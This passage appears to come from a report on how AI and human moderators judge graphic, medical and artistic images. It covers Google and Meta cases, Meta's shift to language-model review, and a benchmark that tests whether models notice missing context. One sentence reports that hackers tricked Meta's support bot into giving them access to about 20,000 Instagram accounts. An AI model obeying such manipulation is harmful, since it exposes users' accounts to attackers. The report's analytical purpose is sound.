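The father then supplied the missing fact by explaining the infection on an appeal form, but Google refused him within days without giving a reason. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in his account and concluded that "no crime occurred". He sent Google the police report, and Google refused him again. In the same week that it disabled his account, Google also disabled the account of a father in Houston over pictures that a paediatrician had requested. The Houston father showed a detective his messages with the paediatrician and the police quickly cleared him, but he did not get his account back either.

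Google had good reasons not to accept an appeal form at face value. An abuser can claim that a picture was for a doctor, and wrongly believing him could leave a child in danger. Google also said that a later search of the San Francisco account found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father did not remember the video but thought it sounded like a private family moment, so its context was uncertain too. But these are much weaker reasons for discounting the police, who had seen the whole account and were the better-informed judge that deferral is meant to reach.

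*Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (Hill, 2022) reported in December that users could now give more context when they appealed a ban, although Google would still remove and report the material. Google now reviews these appeals up to twice, and the user can add information for the second review. According to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, the two fathers still did not recover their accounts, though one retrieved some data that Google had given to the police.

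No one can say how common such mistakes are. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and The New York Times found two wrongly accused fathers. Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suspected that most people in their position would keep quiet because the accusation is so shameful.

### War footage

The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran*, published in September 2026, raised the question of whether a morgue counts as a medical setting. Two Instagram users had posted videos of people who appeared to have died in the Iranian government's crackdown on protesters that January. One caption placed its footage in a Tehran hospital, gave the date and called what had happened a violation of human dignity. The other placed its footage in the morgues of Mashhad and said it revealed the scale of the tragedy. Both captions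 opened with a warning. Meta removed the videos under a rule that bans visible innards in non-medical settings.

When the Board raised the cases, Meta restored both videos for adults only, behind a warning screen. It said that the captions raised awareness and that the bodies were in bags in a medical setting. Meta evidently treated the morgue as medical in these cases. In explaining their purposes to the Board, one user said they were a professional journalist, and the other said they hoped to help families find their dead. Meta's explanation relied on neither statement, only on the captions and the footage.

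A judge may also read a caption but have no authority to act on it. The introduction to Meta's graphic content policy makes room for posts that condemn abuses, but the detailed rules reviewers apply contain no general exception for them. Meta told the Oversight Board that its practice is to "remove content by default" and to consider additional context once a case reaches a more senior team. If that is what happened to the Iranian videos, a model that understood Farsi perfectly would still have removed them unless it noticed the medical setting. The Board does not say whether a person or a machine made the first decision. It notes that much of the value of such footage lies in the first hours and days, when relatives are searching and reporters are trying to establish what happened, so restoring it later recovers only part of that value.

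The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* case involved doubt about both what a video showed and why the user posted it. In November 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City. The caption, in Arabic and English, blamed the Israeli army and tagged human rights groups and news organizations. A classifier removed the post under the rule against visible internal organs. After the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed the post again and could not tell whether any organs were visible. It said that even if they were, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. The classifier had classified the video as a violation when Meta itself couldn't tell whether it showed organs, and had missed the caption, which made that question much less important.

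Meta's system rejected the user's appeal without human review because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. In effect, the appeal went to a judge with the same information and weaknesses as the first. A platform that relies on low confidence to trigger human review would have missed this post both at the initial decision and on appeal.

After the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta had lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove graphic content from Israel and Gaza. In the previous section's terms, it had implicitly raised the loss from a missed violation relative to that from a wrongful removal. Meta did this for safety, when human reviewers were scarce and graphic posts were surging. But the loss from wrongful removals had also risen, because journalists had little access to Gaza and footage from residents was filling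 the gap. The Oversight Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the error. It also found that Meta's automated systems appeared unable to put a warning screen on a graphic video because of a condemning caption, so they may have been unable to take the action Meta eventually chose.

Meta then added the video to a matching bank, a store of files that its systems detect when someone posts them again. Identical videos would now stay up automatically behind the warning screen. This protects other people who post the footage to condemn the strike, but it could also protect someone who posts it to gloat, unless a separate check covers the caption.

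The user's purpose was clear in the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*. About a week after the 7 October attack, a user posted a video on Facebook of a woman on a motorbike begging her kidnappers not to kill her during the attack. Meta's *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023) quotes the caption as asking people to share the video "with the world so that everyone can witness the tragedy". Meta removed the post automatically. The rule at the time banned footage of the moment of such an attack on visible victims, even if the user was condemning the attack, and the Board agreed that the removal had followed the rule. A judge that understood the user's intent would therefore have reached the same verdict.

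Meta changed its rule. It had wanted to protect the hostages' dignity and to stop people from using the videos to celebrate Hamas. It then saw families sharing them to campaign for the hostages' release, and news organizations and the Israeli government sharing them to counter denials of the attack. Around 20 October it began to allow the videos, with a warning screen, when users shared them to condemn, report or call for a release. At first this exception covered only accounts on a list for extra human review, because Meta was unsure that it had enough reviewers. Meta extended it to everyone else on 16 November, and even then only new posts qualified. The useful information in this case was why people in general were sharing the footage, and asking this particular user would have achieved nothing.

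The 1972 photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack raises a similar problem. Facebook removed it from Norwegian users' posts in 2016 under its nudity rules, then reversed itself after public protests, citing the picture's historical importance. The picture's provenance decided the case and was easy to find, because the photograph is one of the most famous of the twentieth century. But a judge that recognized it still needed a rule, or a decision from someone with authority, that its historical importance outweighed the ban on child nudity.

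Some errors about violent images were misreadings of what the image showed. *Instagram Censored Image of Gaza Hospital Bombing, Claims It's Too Sexual* (Biddle, 2023) reported that Instagram and Facebook had removed photographs, reportedly of a bombed hospital, as sexual content. The Oversight Board's ruling on the dermatology video also covers two videos of burn victims after a gas truck exploded in Mexico City. Meta restored one because the burns lacked the redness and blistering that its rule specifies, and the other because the picture darkened when it reached the injuries. The same ruling covers a news organization's video about a Ukrainian soldier who, by the organization's account, crawled for five days out of captivity with his throat cut. Meta restored it because the wound appeared in a still image, which gets a warning screen, whereas moving footage of throat-slitting is forbidden.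 All three posts informed the public about something, but Meta restored them because of what they showed on screen.

### Art

In 2018 the Natural History Museum in Vienna protested that Facebook had removed a photograph of the Venus of Willendorf, a limestone figurine of a naked woman that is roughly 30,000 years old. Facebook's rules made an exception for statues, and the company admitted the error. The object was recognizable as a statue from the photograph, so there was no need to abstain or question the person who posted it.

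A more recent dispute is harder to classify. Emma Shapiro, an American artist living in Spain, collects photographs of women's nipples and turns them into stickers to protest rules that treat male and female nipples differently. In December 2025 Meta suspended the project's Instagram account after she posted a short video of a metal pole covered in the stickers. Dawson (2026) reports in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* that Meta permanently deleted the account the day after she appealed. Her lawyers say the one-click appeal gave her no way to provide context. They have complained to a Spanish regulator under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and Dawson reported no reversal as of July 2026.

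Meta's stated reason was "account integrity", a category that normally covers spam, impersonation and attempts to evade enforcement, so the decision may not have been about nudity. If it was about nudity, more context might not have settled the matter, because the stickers are photographs of real people and an exception written for paintings and sculptures may not cover them. Without a clear reason from Meta, an outsider cannot tell whether the judge misread the video, lacked a fact or applied a rule that Shapiro rejects.

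Neither case tests the hardest problem with art, which is telling a painting from an AI-generated copy that looks the same. Controlled tests of classifiers on artworks are better evidence on this than individual complaints.

### Unread context and missing context

Most of these posts contained enough evidence for a correct verdict under the rules. The table gives the main cause of each error, as far as the published facts allow, and something that could have prevented it.

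| Case | Where the deciding fact was | Main cause | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer symptoms, 2020 | Words inside the image | Unread context | Reading the text |
| Fifteen breast cancer posts, 2024 | Images, captions and hashtags | Unread context | Judging the whole post |
| Father's photographs, 2021 | Medical records outside Google | Missing context | Asking, then checking the answer |
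| Iranian videos, 2026 | Captions and the medical setting | Unread context, or a rule that excluded it | Letting the first judge use the caption |
| Al-Shifa video, 2023 | Caption, with the injury unclear | Unread context and lack of ability | A human reviewer who could apply a warning screen |
| Hostage video, 2023 | Changing use of the footage by others | The rule | Revising the rule sooner |
| Napalm photograph, 2016 | The picture's history | The rule | An exception for historic images |
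| Venus of Willendorf, 2018 | The image itself | Lack of ability | A judge that recognizes statues |

A judge can wrongly remove an image whose purpose makes it acceptable, either because the judge failed to use the available context or because the context was missing. A platform can tell which happened by showing the complete post to someone who knows the language and the rules. If that person can settle the case, the judge failed to use the context it had. A Portuguese speaker could have settled the breast cancer post in seconds, but judging the father's photographs required information they didn't contain.

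The distinction matters because abstaining does not make a judge read context it has ignored. A judge that ignores captions and abstains whenever purpose matters will put the cancer charity's post in the same queue as the leering one. If it asks questions instead, it will ask users for facts they have already stated. It may also be too confident to abstain, as the classifier was in the Al-Shifa case. Abstaining is useful here mainly because it can reveal a fault. If a judge replies "No caption supplied" about a post that has one, engineers know they need to connect it to the captions.

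In the father's case, where context was missing, Google had his answer and the judgment of the police, who were better informed, but it did not change its verdict. A platform that asks for context should decide beforehand what evidence would lead it to reverse a verdict.

### Posts that wrongly stayed up

Almost all of these cases are wrongful removals, partly because users whose posts are removed have an obvious reason to appeal. When a harmful post stays up, the person it harms may never see it, and other viewers may scroll past without reporting it. The published cases may therefore overstate how prone AI judges are to removing too much.

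Missing context can also lead a system to leave harmful content up. The Oversight Board describes a Facebook post with a picture of a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and a Polish text about "curtains that hang themselves". Meta's automated systems missed both the allusion to suicide and the user's profile, where the user openly identified as transphobic. The Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post up.

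In 2024 the Board ruled on two AI-made nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Both cases depended on whether the woman had consented, which the image alone couldn't show. Meta removed the American image from Facebook and, relying on media reports, added it to a matching bank. There were no such reports about the Indian image, and Meta left it up until the Board selected the case. Most victims are private people who won't be in the news, and a judge can't ask a woman whether she consented if it doesn't know who she is. To address this, the Board treated AI generation itself as a sign that the person had not consented, so that a platform could act without waiting for her to find the picture.

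## Platform records: how posts are routed, appealed and restored

The Oversight Board's rulings cover only a tiny fraction of the posts Meta removes. Meta's own counts are incomplete, but they cover many more posts and give some idea of how often a doubtful post reaches a human reviewer and how often anyone asks the poster for context.

### From classifier to appeal

Software usually checks a new post on Facebook or Instagram before a person does. One system compares images and videos with files stored in Meta's matching banks. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that Meta turns each stored file into a string of data called a hash. When a new post matches, Meta can delete it, put a warning screen on it or leave it alone. Classifiers also score posts. According to the Oversight Board, they take three factors into account: how likely a violation is, how severe it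 would be and how widely the post is spreading. Depending on the result, the post stays up, comes down or goes to a human reviewer. Severity and spread affect how much harm a wrong verdict would do, but none of the three factors shows whether context is missing.

Viewers can also report a post, but a report does not guarantee a review. When an Instagram user reported the AI-made nude image of an Indian public figure as pornography, Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without anyone reviewing it. The system also closed the user's appeal automatically, so the image stayed up by default, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024).

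Reviewers who do see a post record little of their reasoning. In the case about news reporting on the Taliban, Meta told the Oversight Board that moderators do not have to document their reasons beyond classifying the violation. Two reviewers had missed the exception for reporting, and Meta could not explain why. Without a record of the reasons, a platform will struggle to tell whether its reviewers lacked context or overlooked it.

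A user whose post comes down can usually appeal. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from TSPA, a professional association for content moderation workers, an appeal that repeats the original review process will agree with it more often but also repeat its mistakes. Including the user's explanation and history can correct those mistakes, but it costs more. The guide says platforms often limit automation in appeals to setting priorities, making low-impact decisions and handling users who abuse the system, because appeals are meant to catch errors made elsewhere. Meta's automatic rejection of the Al-Shifa appeal went well beyond these uses.

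Wrongful removals can also add strikes to an account, which lead to posting restrictions, and the Oversight Board warns that automation can add strikes quickly enough to disable the account. Strikes break the theory section's assumption that the verdict on one post doesn't change the loss on another. They make wrongful removals worse for anyone who posts about the same sensitive subject every week, such as a breast cancer charity. Warning screens can also limit a post's reach. When Meta restored the hostage video behind one, it stopped recommending the video to other users, and the Board doubted that such limits were proportionate for posts that draw attention to abuses.

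### Which exceptions a reviewer may apply

YouTube has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic (EDSA) content. In April 2026, YouTube wrote that "our content reviewers" decide case by case whether a video qualifies, so ordinary reviewers could apply the exception. By July, it had changed the wording to "we assess", which could describe a model as well as a person. Under either wording, the judge first looks for a violation and then for enough context to excuse it. Surgery footage with open wounds is more likely to stay up if the video gives the type of operation and the reason for it, and less likely if the title promises to "gross out" the viewer. Staged killings are more likely to stay up if production credits make clear that they are staged.

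YouTube also specifies where the context has to be. A title or description can count, but comments, tags and channel descriptions may not, because viewers don't always see them. For graphic violence and other categories that risk the most harm, the context must be in the picture or sound. A judge can check this without guessing at the uploader's state of mind or asking anybody. But the rule favours people who know about it. A surgeon who uploads silent footage for students and explains it in a pinned comment may lose the exception despite the educational purpose.

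Storyboard18's *YouTube loosens content moderation rules, citing 'public interest'* describes training materials that The New York Times reviewed in 2025. They told YouTube's moderators to escalate a public-interest video, instead of deleting it, when its value as free expression might outweigh the risk of harm. That December, YouTube added mentions of public-interest content to several of its published policies, including the one on nudity (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

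Only specialists can grant Meta's broadest exception, the newsworthiness allowance, which lets a post that breaks a rule stay up if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Meta introduced it in 2016 after the criticism over the napalm photograph. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* (2024), reviewers consider whether a post might qualify and then escalate it to the Content Policy team. Meta has allowed a Ukrainian Defence Ministry video that briefly showed a charred body, but limited it to adults and put it behind a warning screen. It also allowed a Brazilian politician's post that criticized the government's neglect of cinema and included a film clip with visible nipples.

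The specialists rarely use this power. From June 2024 to June 2025 Meta documented 44 newsworthiness decisions, 20 of them for politicians, compared with 69 in the year to June 2023. Six of the 44 were "scaled", meaning they could apply to more than one post. Even so, 44 decisions is fewer than one a week for two apps of this size. Many posts that might qualify probably never reach the team, because a classifier removes them or a reviewer doesn't recognize the public interest.

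A model that replaced those reviewers would have to recognize both that a post breaks a rule and that someone with more authority might excuse it. Meta's published factors, such as whether a country is at war, would be of limited help. The Board asked Meta to explain how it weighs them, and in August 2026 Meta listed that recommendation as needing no further action.

### How many more posts reach a person

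In 30 days of early 2023, Meta sent human reviewers an extra 2,500 breast cancer posts that it would previously have removed. This is the clearest public figure on deferral, and it averages about 80 extra posts a day, a small burden for a company of Meta's size. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025), the company also committed to using manual review where it is less confident in its automation.

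But the 2,500 are all the posts that reached a reviewer, including any that reviewers then removed. If reviewers removed most of them, the change achieved little, but if they kept most of them up, the old system had been making more than a thousand errors a month on one subject in one app.

### Asking for context

When users appeal, Meta lets them indicate what they intended, for example that a post was a joke or was meant to raise awareness. Meta added this option on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November. The Oversight Board had recommended it after Meta removed a comment that used a meme to criticize denial of the Armenian genocide.

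In February 2024 Meta received more than seven million appeals, and eight in ten of the people appealing gave context. Of those, one in five said they had meant to raise awareness (roughly 1.1 million appeals), and one in three said "it was a joke" (roughly 1.9 million).

Meta and the Board describe the seven million appeals differently. The Board says they were appeals against removals under the hate speech rules. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) gives a total of more than 7.3 million across Facebook and Instagram and describes the feature as "generic for any policy", which suggests that the total covers every kind of appeal. The published figures do not show which description is correct. If the Board is right, the shares may reveal little about medical or war images, since hardly anyone would appeal the removal of a tumour photograph by calling it a joke.

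There seems to be no public figure for how often the added context changed the outcome, which matters more than how many people used the feature. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* credits the feature with limiting wrongful removals of satire and awareness-raising posts, but the number of people who used it cannot establish that.

The high response rate suggests that people who have just lost a post are willing to explain it, which answers the theory section's worry that honest posters might not reply. Their explanations may not be informative, though, because anyone whose insult Meta removed can pick "it was a joke" from a menu. The TSPA guide argues that deliberate rule-breakers are unlikely to waste time on appeals, which gives some reason to trust the explanations. But it also says that one-click appeals attract many users with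 little chance of success, so the argument is weaker where appealing is easy. Meta could measure how informative the explanations are by having a second reviewer judge a random sample of appeals without them, then investigating the cases where the two verdicts differ.

Asking at the appeal stage also means asking after the post is down. Meta contacts some users earlier. When its systems detect that someone is about to publish a possible violation, they alert the user, who can edit the post first. After Meta removed a comment calling someone a "cowardly bot" in an argument about Russian protests, the Board had recommended that Meta help users revise and repost. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered these alerts, which is more than a million a day and over four times the daily rate of appeals in February 2024. Of these, 17 million fell under the rules on bullying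 and harassment.

The alert warns posters without asking for missing facts, but Meta could ask for them at the same moment. If someone is about to post a photograph of a wound without a caption, the platform could ask what it shows and why they are sharing it. The poster is still there to answer, and the question would delay an honest one by only a few seconds, though it would also show a dishonest one what to write.

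### One verdict for every copy

A matching bank can repeat one mistake on every copy of a file. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that reworked the crest of the national police to show officers beating someone on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later because a reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of content linked to criminal organizations. By then the post had three views. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before a file enters such a bank, so either both made the same mistake or the rule wasn't followed.

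Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of the appeals, or 98%. Reviewers kept recognizing that individual copies of the cartoon were harmless, while the bank continued to trigger removals. The user in the Board's case lost the appeal because Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, on incitement to violence. The successful appeals alerted Meta's engineers, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later. Meta reversed all the remaining removals only after the Board took the case, so every removal of this file was an error, including those upheld on appeal. Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals.

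In Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (2023), the company said it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can look at the file again, which in effect makes the matching bank abstain. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, saying that figures for one part of a larger system could mislead.

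The cartoon broke no rule whoever posted it, so removing it from the bank solved the problem. That would not work for the morgue photograph because the verdict on each copy depends on its caption, as with the Al-Shifa video. Meta says banks can also give guidance to reviewers looking at a stored file. That suits such a photograph better, because the match could supply the provenance while the reviewer reads the caption.

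### Language models take over human reviews

In March 2026 Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Meta promises that each system will take over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing methods in tests. People will still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as final appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police. Those examples would cover the two fathers whose accounts Google disabled, had they been on Facebook, but they don't include an ordinary appeal over a single breast cancer photograph.

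In Meta's early tests, one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Others detected scams and impersonation by combining signs that look harmless separately. The new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. If they read captions well in all those languages, they could prevent many of the errors in the case reports. However, none of the tests Meta described involved medical, war or art images. The announcement also lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the work better suited to technology. Some of that work is repetitive, but it also includes footage like the Iranian morgue videos.

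The same announcement introduced a support assistant that helps users see why a post came down and how to appeal. It usually responds in under five seconds, so it might be a good place to ask for missing context. But acting on what users tell it has risks. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that hackers tricked Meta's support bot into giving them access to other people's accounts, in an attack that affected about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

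In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Meta planned for AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of that shift to 2025 and adds that the models learn from past human decisions. They would therefore learn the reviewers' mistakes as well as their skill. And if reviewers could only keep a post up or remove it, the training data would not show when a reviewer could not tell which was right.

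In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the company's moderation systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that should stay up. They also said that some moderation teams had lost up to half their staff. One employee quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) called human reviewers "kind of essential for making these nuanced decisions" and said it had become much harder to reach someone who could help with a highly nuanced case. If so, there are now fewer people a model could defer to.

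*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. The rise may partly reflect more people reporting to the group, and the count does not separate decisions by language models from other decisions.

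Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. These figures and the employees' complaints can both be true, because a system can improve on average while getting worse at a rare kind of post.

### What an average error rate hides

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a starting point for seeing how this could happen. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. Suppose that human reviewers remove 10,000 posts and make 1,000 mistakes. Suppose also that the verdict depended on context for only 200 of the posts, and that the reviewers got 60 of those wrong. If language models then make 13% fewer mistakes overall, the result could look like this:

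| Wrongful removals | Among 200 context-dependent posts | Among 9,800 other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Language models | 120 | 750 | 870 |

In this example, the models' error rate on context-dependent posts doubles from 30% to 60%, although total errors fall by 13%. All the numbers except the 13% and the one-in-ten rate are invented, and the models could equally be better at both kinds of post. Outsiders cannot tell which is true because Meta reports accuracy by app and gives no separate figure for context-dependent posts.

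Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on its two apps. Most of that content is uncontroversial and was never at risk of removal, so the figure would be small even if the company removed every breast cancer post. A rate below 0.1% could still mean a great many errors, because people produce hundreds of billions of posts, comments and other items on the apps each quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

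A quarterly average can also hide a brief rise in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent, except that wrongful removals more than doubled for "a very brief period" because of a bug. For footage like the Iranian videos, the error rate during such a period could be the only one that matters.

All of these rates depend on someone knowing the right verdict. Meta tests its models against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers, which is a sensible way to check whether a model misreads wounds or captions. It is less useful when context is missing, because even an experienced reviewer who sees only the post cannot know its purpose. If the reviewer and the model both remove a photograph that a father took for a doctor, the removal will count as correct.

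The labels themselves can change. Meta attributed part of an apparent rise in nudity and graphic content in late 2025 to changes in reviewer training and procedures, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples. In March 2026 it said it was also starting to use AI to measure how common violations are. If similar models both enforce the rules and label the samples, the measurements will miss errors the models share.

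## Experiments: do models notice that context is missing?

A platform can't tell from its own records whether a model withholds verdicts when it should, because the reviewers who check the model usually lack the same facts it does. Researchers can avoid this problem by building cases that they know are missing a fact. Lu and colleagues did this in May 2026 with *RuleSafe-VL*, which tests models on 2,166 posts that each combine an image with text. The evidence is enough for a verdict in 918 of them but not in the other 1,248.

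### From policy text to verdict

Lu and colleagues collected 186 statements from the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury. They discarded some, merged others, and split the resulting 24 into 93 "atomic rules", each the smallest condition that someone can check separately. Of the 93, 37 concern what a post shows, 24 concern its setting or audience, and 32 concern its purpose. They also recorded 92 relations between rules. One rule can override another, determine whether it applies, make it stricter or looser, or leave it unaffected.

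An invented example in the same format shows how the scheme classifies a case. Suppose a policy bans photographs of graphic injuries and has three atomic rules: the post shows a graphic injury, its purpose is medical teaching, and its audience is children. The first rule triggers the ban, the second overrides it, and the third makes it stricter. A user posts a photograph of an open leg wound with the caption "Day three". The injury rule applies, but nothing in the post establishes its purpose or audience. The user might be a nurse teaching students to recognize an infection, in which case the post may stay up, or might want to shock people, in which case it comes down. The case is therefore underdetermined. If the caption had been "Wound care for nursing students: signs of infection", the exception would apply and the case would be decidable, because the post would comply with the policy.

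The formal definition represents a policy as a graph G, whose nodes are atomic rules and whose edges are the relations between them. A post activates a subgraph S, made up of the rules the post satisfies and the relations among those rules. The case is decidable if S entails exactly one verdict.

This definition has a gap because S doesn't distinguish an unknown purpose from one that is clearly absent. Annotators marked a rule as active only if the post directly supported it, so both cases count as inactive. In the example, the captions "Day three" and "Posted this to gross you out" would therefore activate the same single rule, although the second makes the purpose clear. The gap probably had little effect on the labels, because the annotators' worksheet also included an instruction not to force a verdict where missing context could change the outcome.

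GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.6 model did some of the labelling. Each judged every case twice, and experts reviewed the 1,161 cases on which the four judgments were not unanimous. The experts changed or resolved 440 of these and removed 86 that they could not settle. They also audited 300 of the unanimous cases. About half of the final cases were unanimous, so several hundred were never audited and could contain mistakes that both models made.

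### Results on the four tasks

A model has to identify which atomic rules a post satisfies, work out from the policy text how the rules affect one another, classify a post as decidable or underdetermined, and give a verdict on an underdetermined post after learning its audience and purpose. Most of the scores are macro-F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision, which is how often the model is right when it gives that answer, with recall, which is the share of cases deserving that answer that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages these F1 scores with equal weight, so a model can't score well by getting only the more common answer right.

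| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best of ten models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the rules that apply | 56.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Work out the relations between rules | 55.5 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Classify a case as decidable or underdetermined | 51.7 | 38.6 | 58.6 | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Give a verdict once context is supplied | 64.0 | 62.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
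| Get every supplied context right for the same post (% of posts) | 30.0 | 28.5 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The expert figures average two trained people who worked through 450 cases with the same instructions as the models. (An appendix table lists the 55.5 for relations under GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-5.4, so it is unclear which of the two took that test.)

The relations matter because most exceptions for purpose depend on them. In 30 of the 31 relations where one rule overrides another, a rule about purpose overrides a rule about what the post shows. LLaVAGuard-7B, a small model trained for moderation, scored higher than any other model on rules about what a post shows, with an F1 of 83.7, but scored zero on overrides. It may recognize a bare breast better than Claude does and still fail to apply the exception for a medical purpose. Its size doesn't explain the zero, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a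 general model of the same size, scored 38.2 on overrides.

### Telling decidable cases from underdetermined ones

Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that anyone can download, had the best score on this task, 64.5. On the complete set, where 58% of cases are underdetermined, a model that ignored the posts would score about 50 by guessing at random and about 37 by always answering "underdetermined". The published results are consistent with a test on equal numbers of underdetermined and decidable cases, where random guessing still scores 50 and giving the same answer every time scores 33.3. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored exactly 33.3 on both nudity and graphic injury because it called every case decidable.

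GPT-5.4's 51.7 is therefore hardly better than a coin toss, and Gemini's 38.6 is close to the score for always giving the same answer. Each model's accuracy on each kind of case, averaged here over the three policy areas, shows what went wrong.

| Model | Decidable cases it recognized | Underdetermined cases it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 91% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 43% |
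| Qwen3-VL-4B | 53% | 78% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36% | 91% |

A platform using GPT-5.4 with this prompt would treat three in four underdetermined posts as ready for a verdict. One using InternVL, another small open model, would catch nearly all of them but would also delay almost two thirds of the posts it could have decided at once. Both GPT-5.4 and Claude missed more underdetermined cases in nudity than in graphic injury. Claude recognized 33% in nudity and 54% in graphic injury.

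Lu and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding the atomic rules and their relations to the prompt raised most scores by at most 5.5 points, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. Prompting the models to consider whether the policy had several conditions, and whether these interacted, helped even less and lowered Claude's score by 4.4. The highest score under any of these prompts was 66.9, which was 22 points below the experts' score.

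Even the better scores may overstate how well models notice a missing fact. For decidable cases, the researchers looked for posts whose evidence supported a verdict. For underdetermined cases, they started from rules that need an absent fact, then found images to match descriptions drafted by a language model. The two groups may therefore differ in style, and a model could learn to tell them apart without identifying what is missing. When the models saw only the text of each post, GPT-5.4's score rose from 51.7 to 68.0 and Claude's rose from 58.6 to 66.1. Those gains would fit this explanation, although the comparison isn't exact because the researchers labelled separately whether the text alone was enough.

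### Do the strongest models force a verdict?

Lu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may give a verdict when they should leave the matter uncertain. They point to cases where the text and image, even together, are not enough for a verdict. In these cases, GPT-5.4's accuracy is 10.6% and Claude's is 7.4%, while InternVL's is 55.3%.

A model that forced verdicts should do very well on cases where the text, the image and the pair are each enough, because "decidable" is then always correct. But GPT-5.4's accuracy on these cases is only 16.2%, and Claude's is 8.2%. These figures can't be accuracy on the complete post, since GPT-5.4 recognized 81% of decidable cases when it saw the image and text together. The appendix doesn't define the measure, but it contains separate prompts for the text, the image and the pair. Most likely, a model gets credit for a case only if it is right under all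 three prompts, which random guessing would achieve 12.5% of the time. If so, a single wrong answer fails the case, and a low figure doesn't show which way the model erred.

The breakdown is therefore poor evidence for the claim, but the claim is probably right about this test. GPT-5.4 and Gemini recognized most decidable cases but missed most underdetermined ones, and Claude showed the same tendency less strongly.

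The prompt may have pushed models that follow instructions closely towards a verdict. One line forbids them to "default to underdetermined" just because some information could be missing, and no line warns against giving a verdict without enough information. But the wording probably isn't the whole explanation, because the published prompt that adds the atomic rules drops the line about defaulting, and GPT-5.4 did worse with that prompt.

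The labelling also suggests that instructions matter. A Claude 4.6 model agreed with GPT-5.5 on about half the final cases when both followed the annotators' guidelines. If that model was the Claude Opus 4.6 in the test, and it had repeated those judgments, it would have scored as low as 58.6 only by getting most of the remaining cases wrong. It probably answered many cases differently under the shorter test prompt.

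### Using the missing fact once it arrives

Claude scored 67.1 on giving a verdict when context was supplied. A stricter measure requires a model to judge the same post correctly under every audience and purpose in the test. For the leg wound, that could mean allowing the post when it is meant for teaching and removing it when the poster has no such purpose. With two contexts, random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, succeeded on 35.4% of posts, and the experts succeeded on 84.2%.

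Several open models barely used the context. InternVL was right 99.5% of the time when the post broke the rules and 22.4% when it complied, so it mostly removed posts regardless of context. Telling it a post's purpose would usually not change its decision, so by the theory section's formula, asking about purpose would have almost no value. The frontier models were more balanced, but GPT-5.4 and Claude were right only about half the time when the stated purpose was public safety.

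*RuleSafe-VL* covers a narrow range of missing facts. The audience is either general or child-oriented, and the purpose is medical, educational, public safety or none. It leaves out provenance, and it also leaves out reporting news and condemning violence, two purposes that decide many disputes about war footage. Medical purposes appear in only 37 of the 2,194 combinations of audience and purpose, too few to conclude much about photographs like the charity's.

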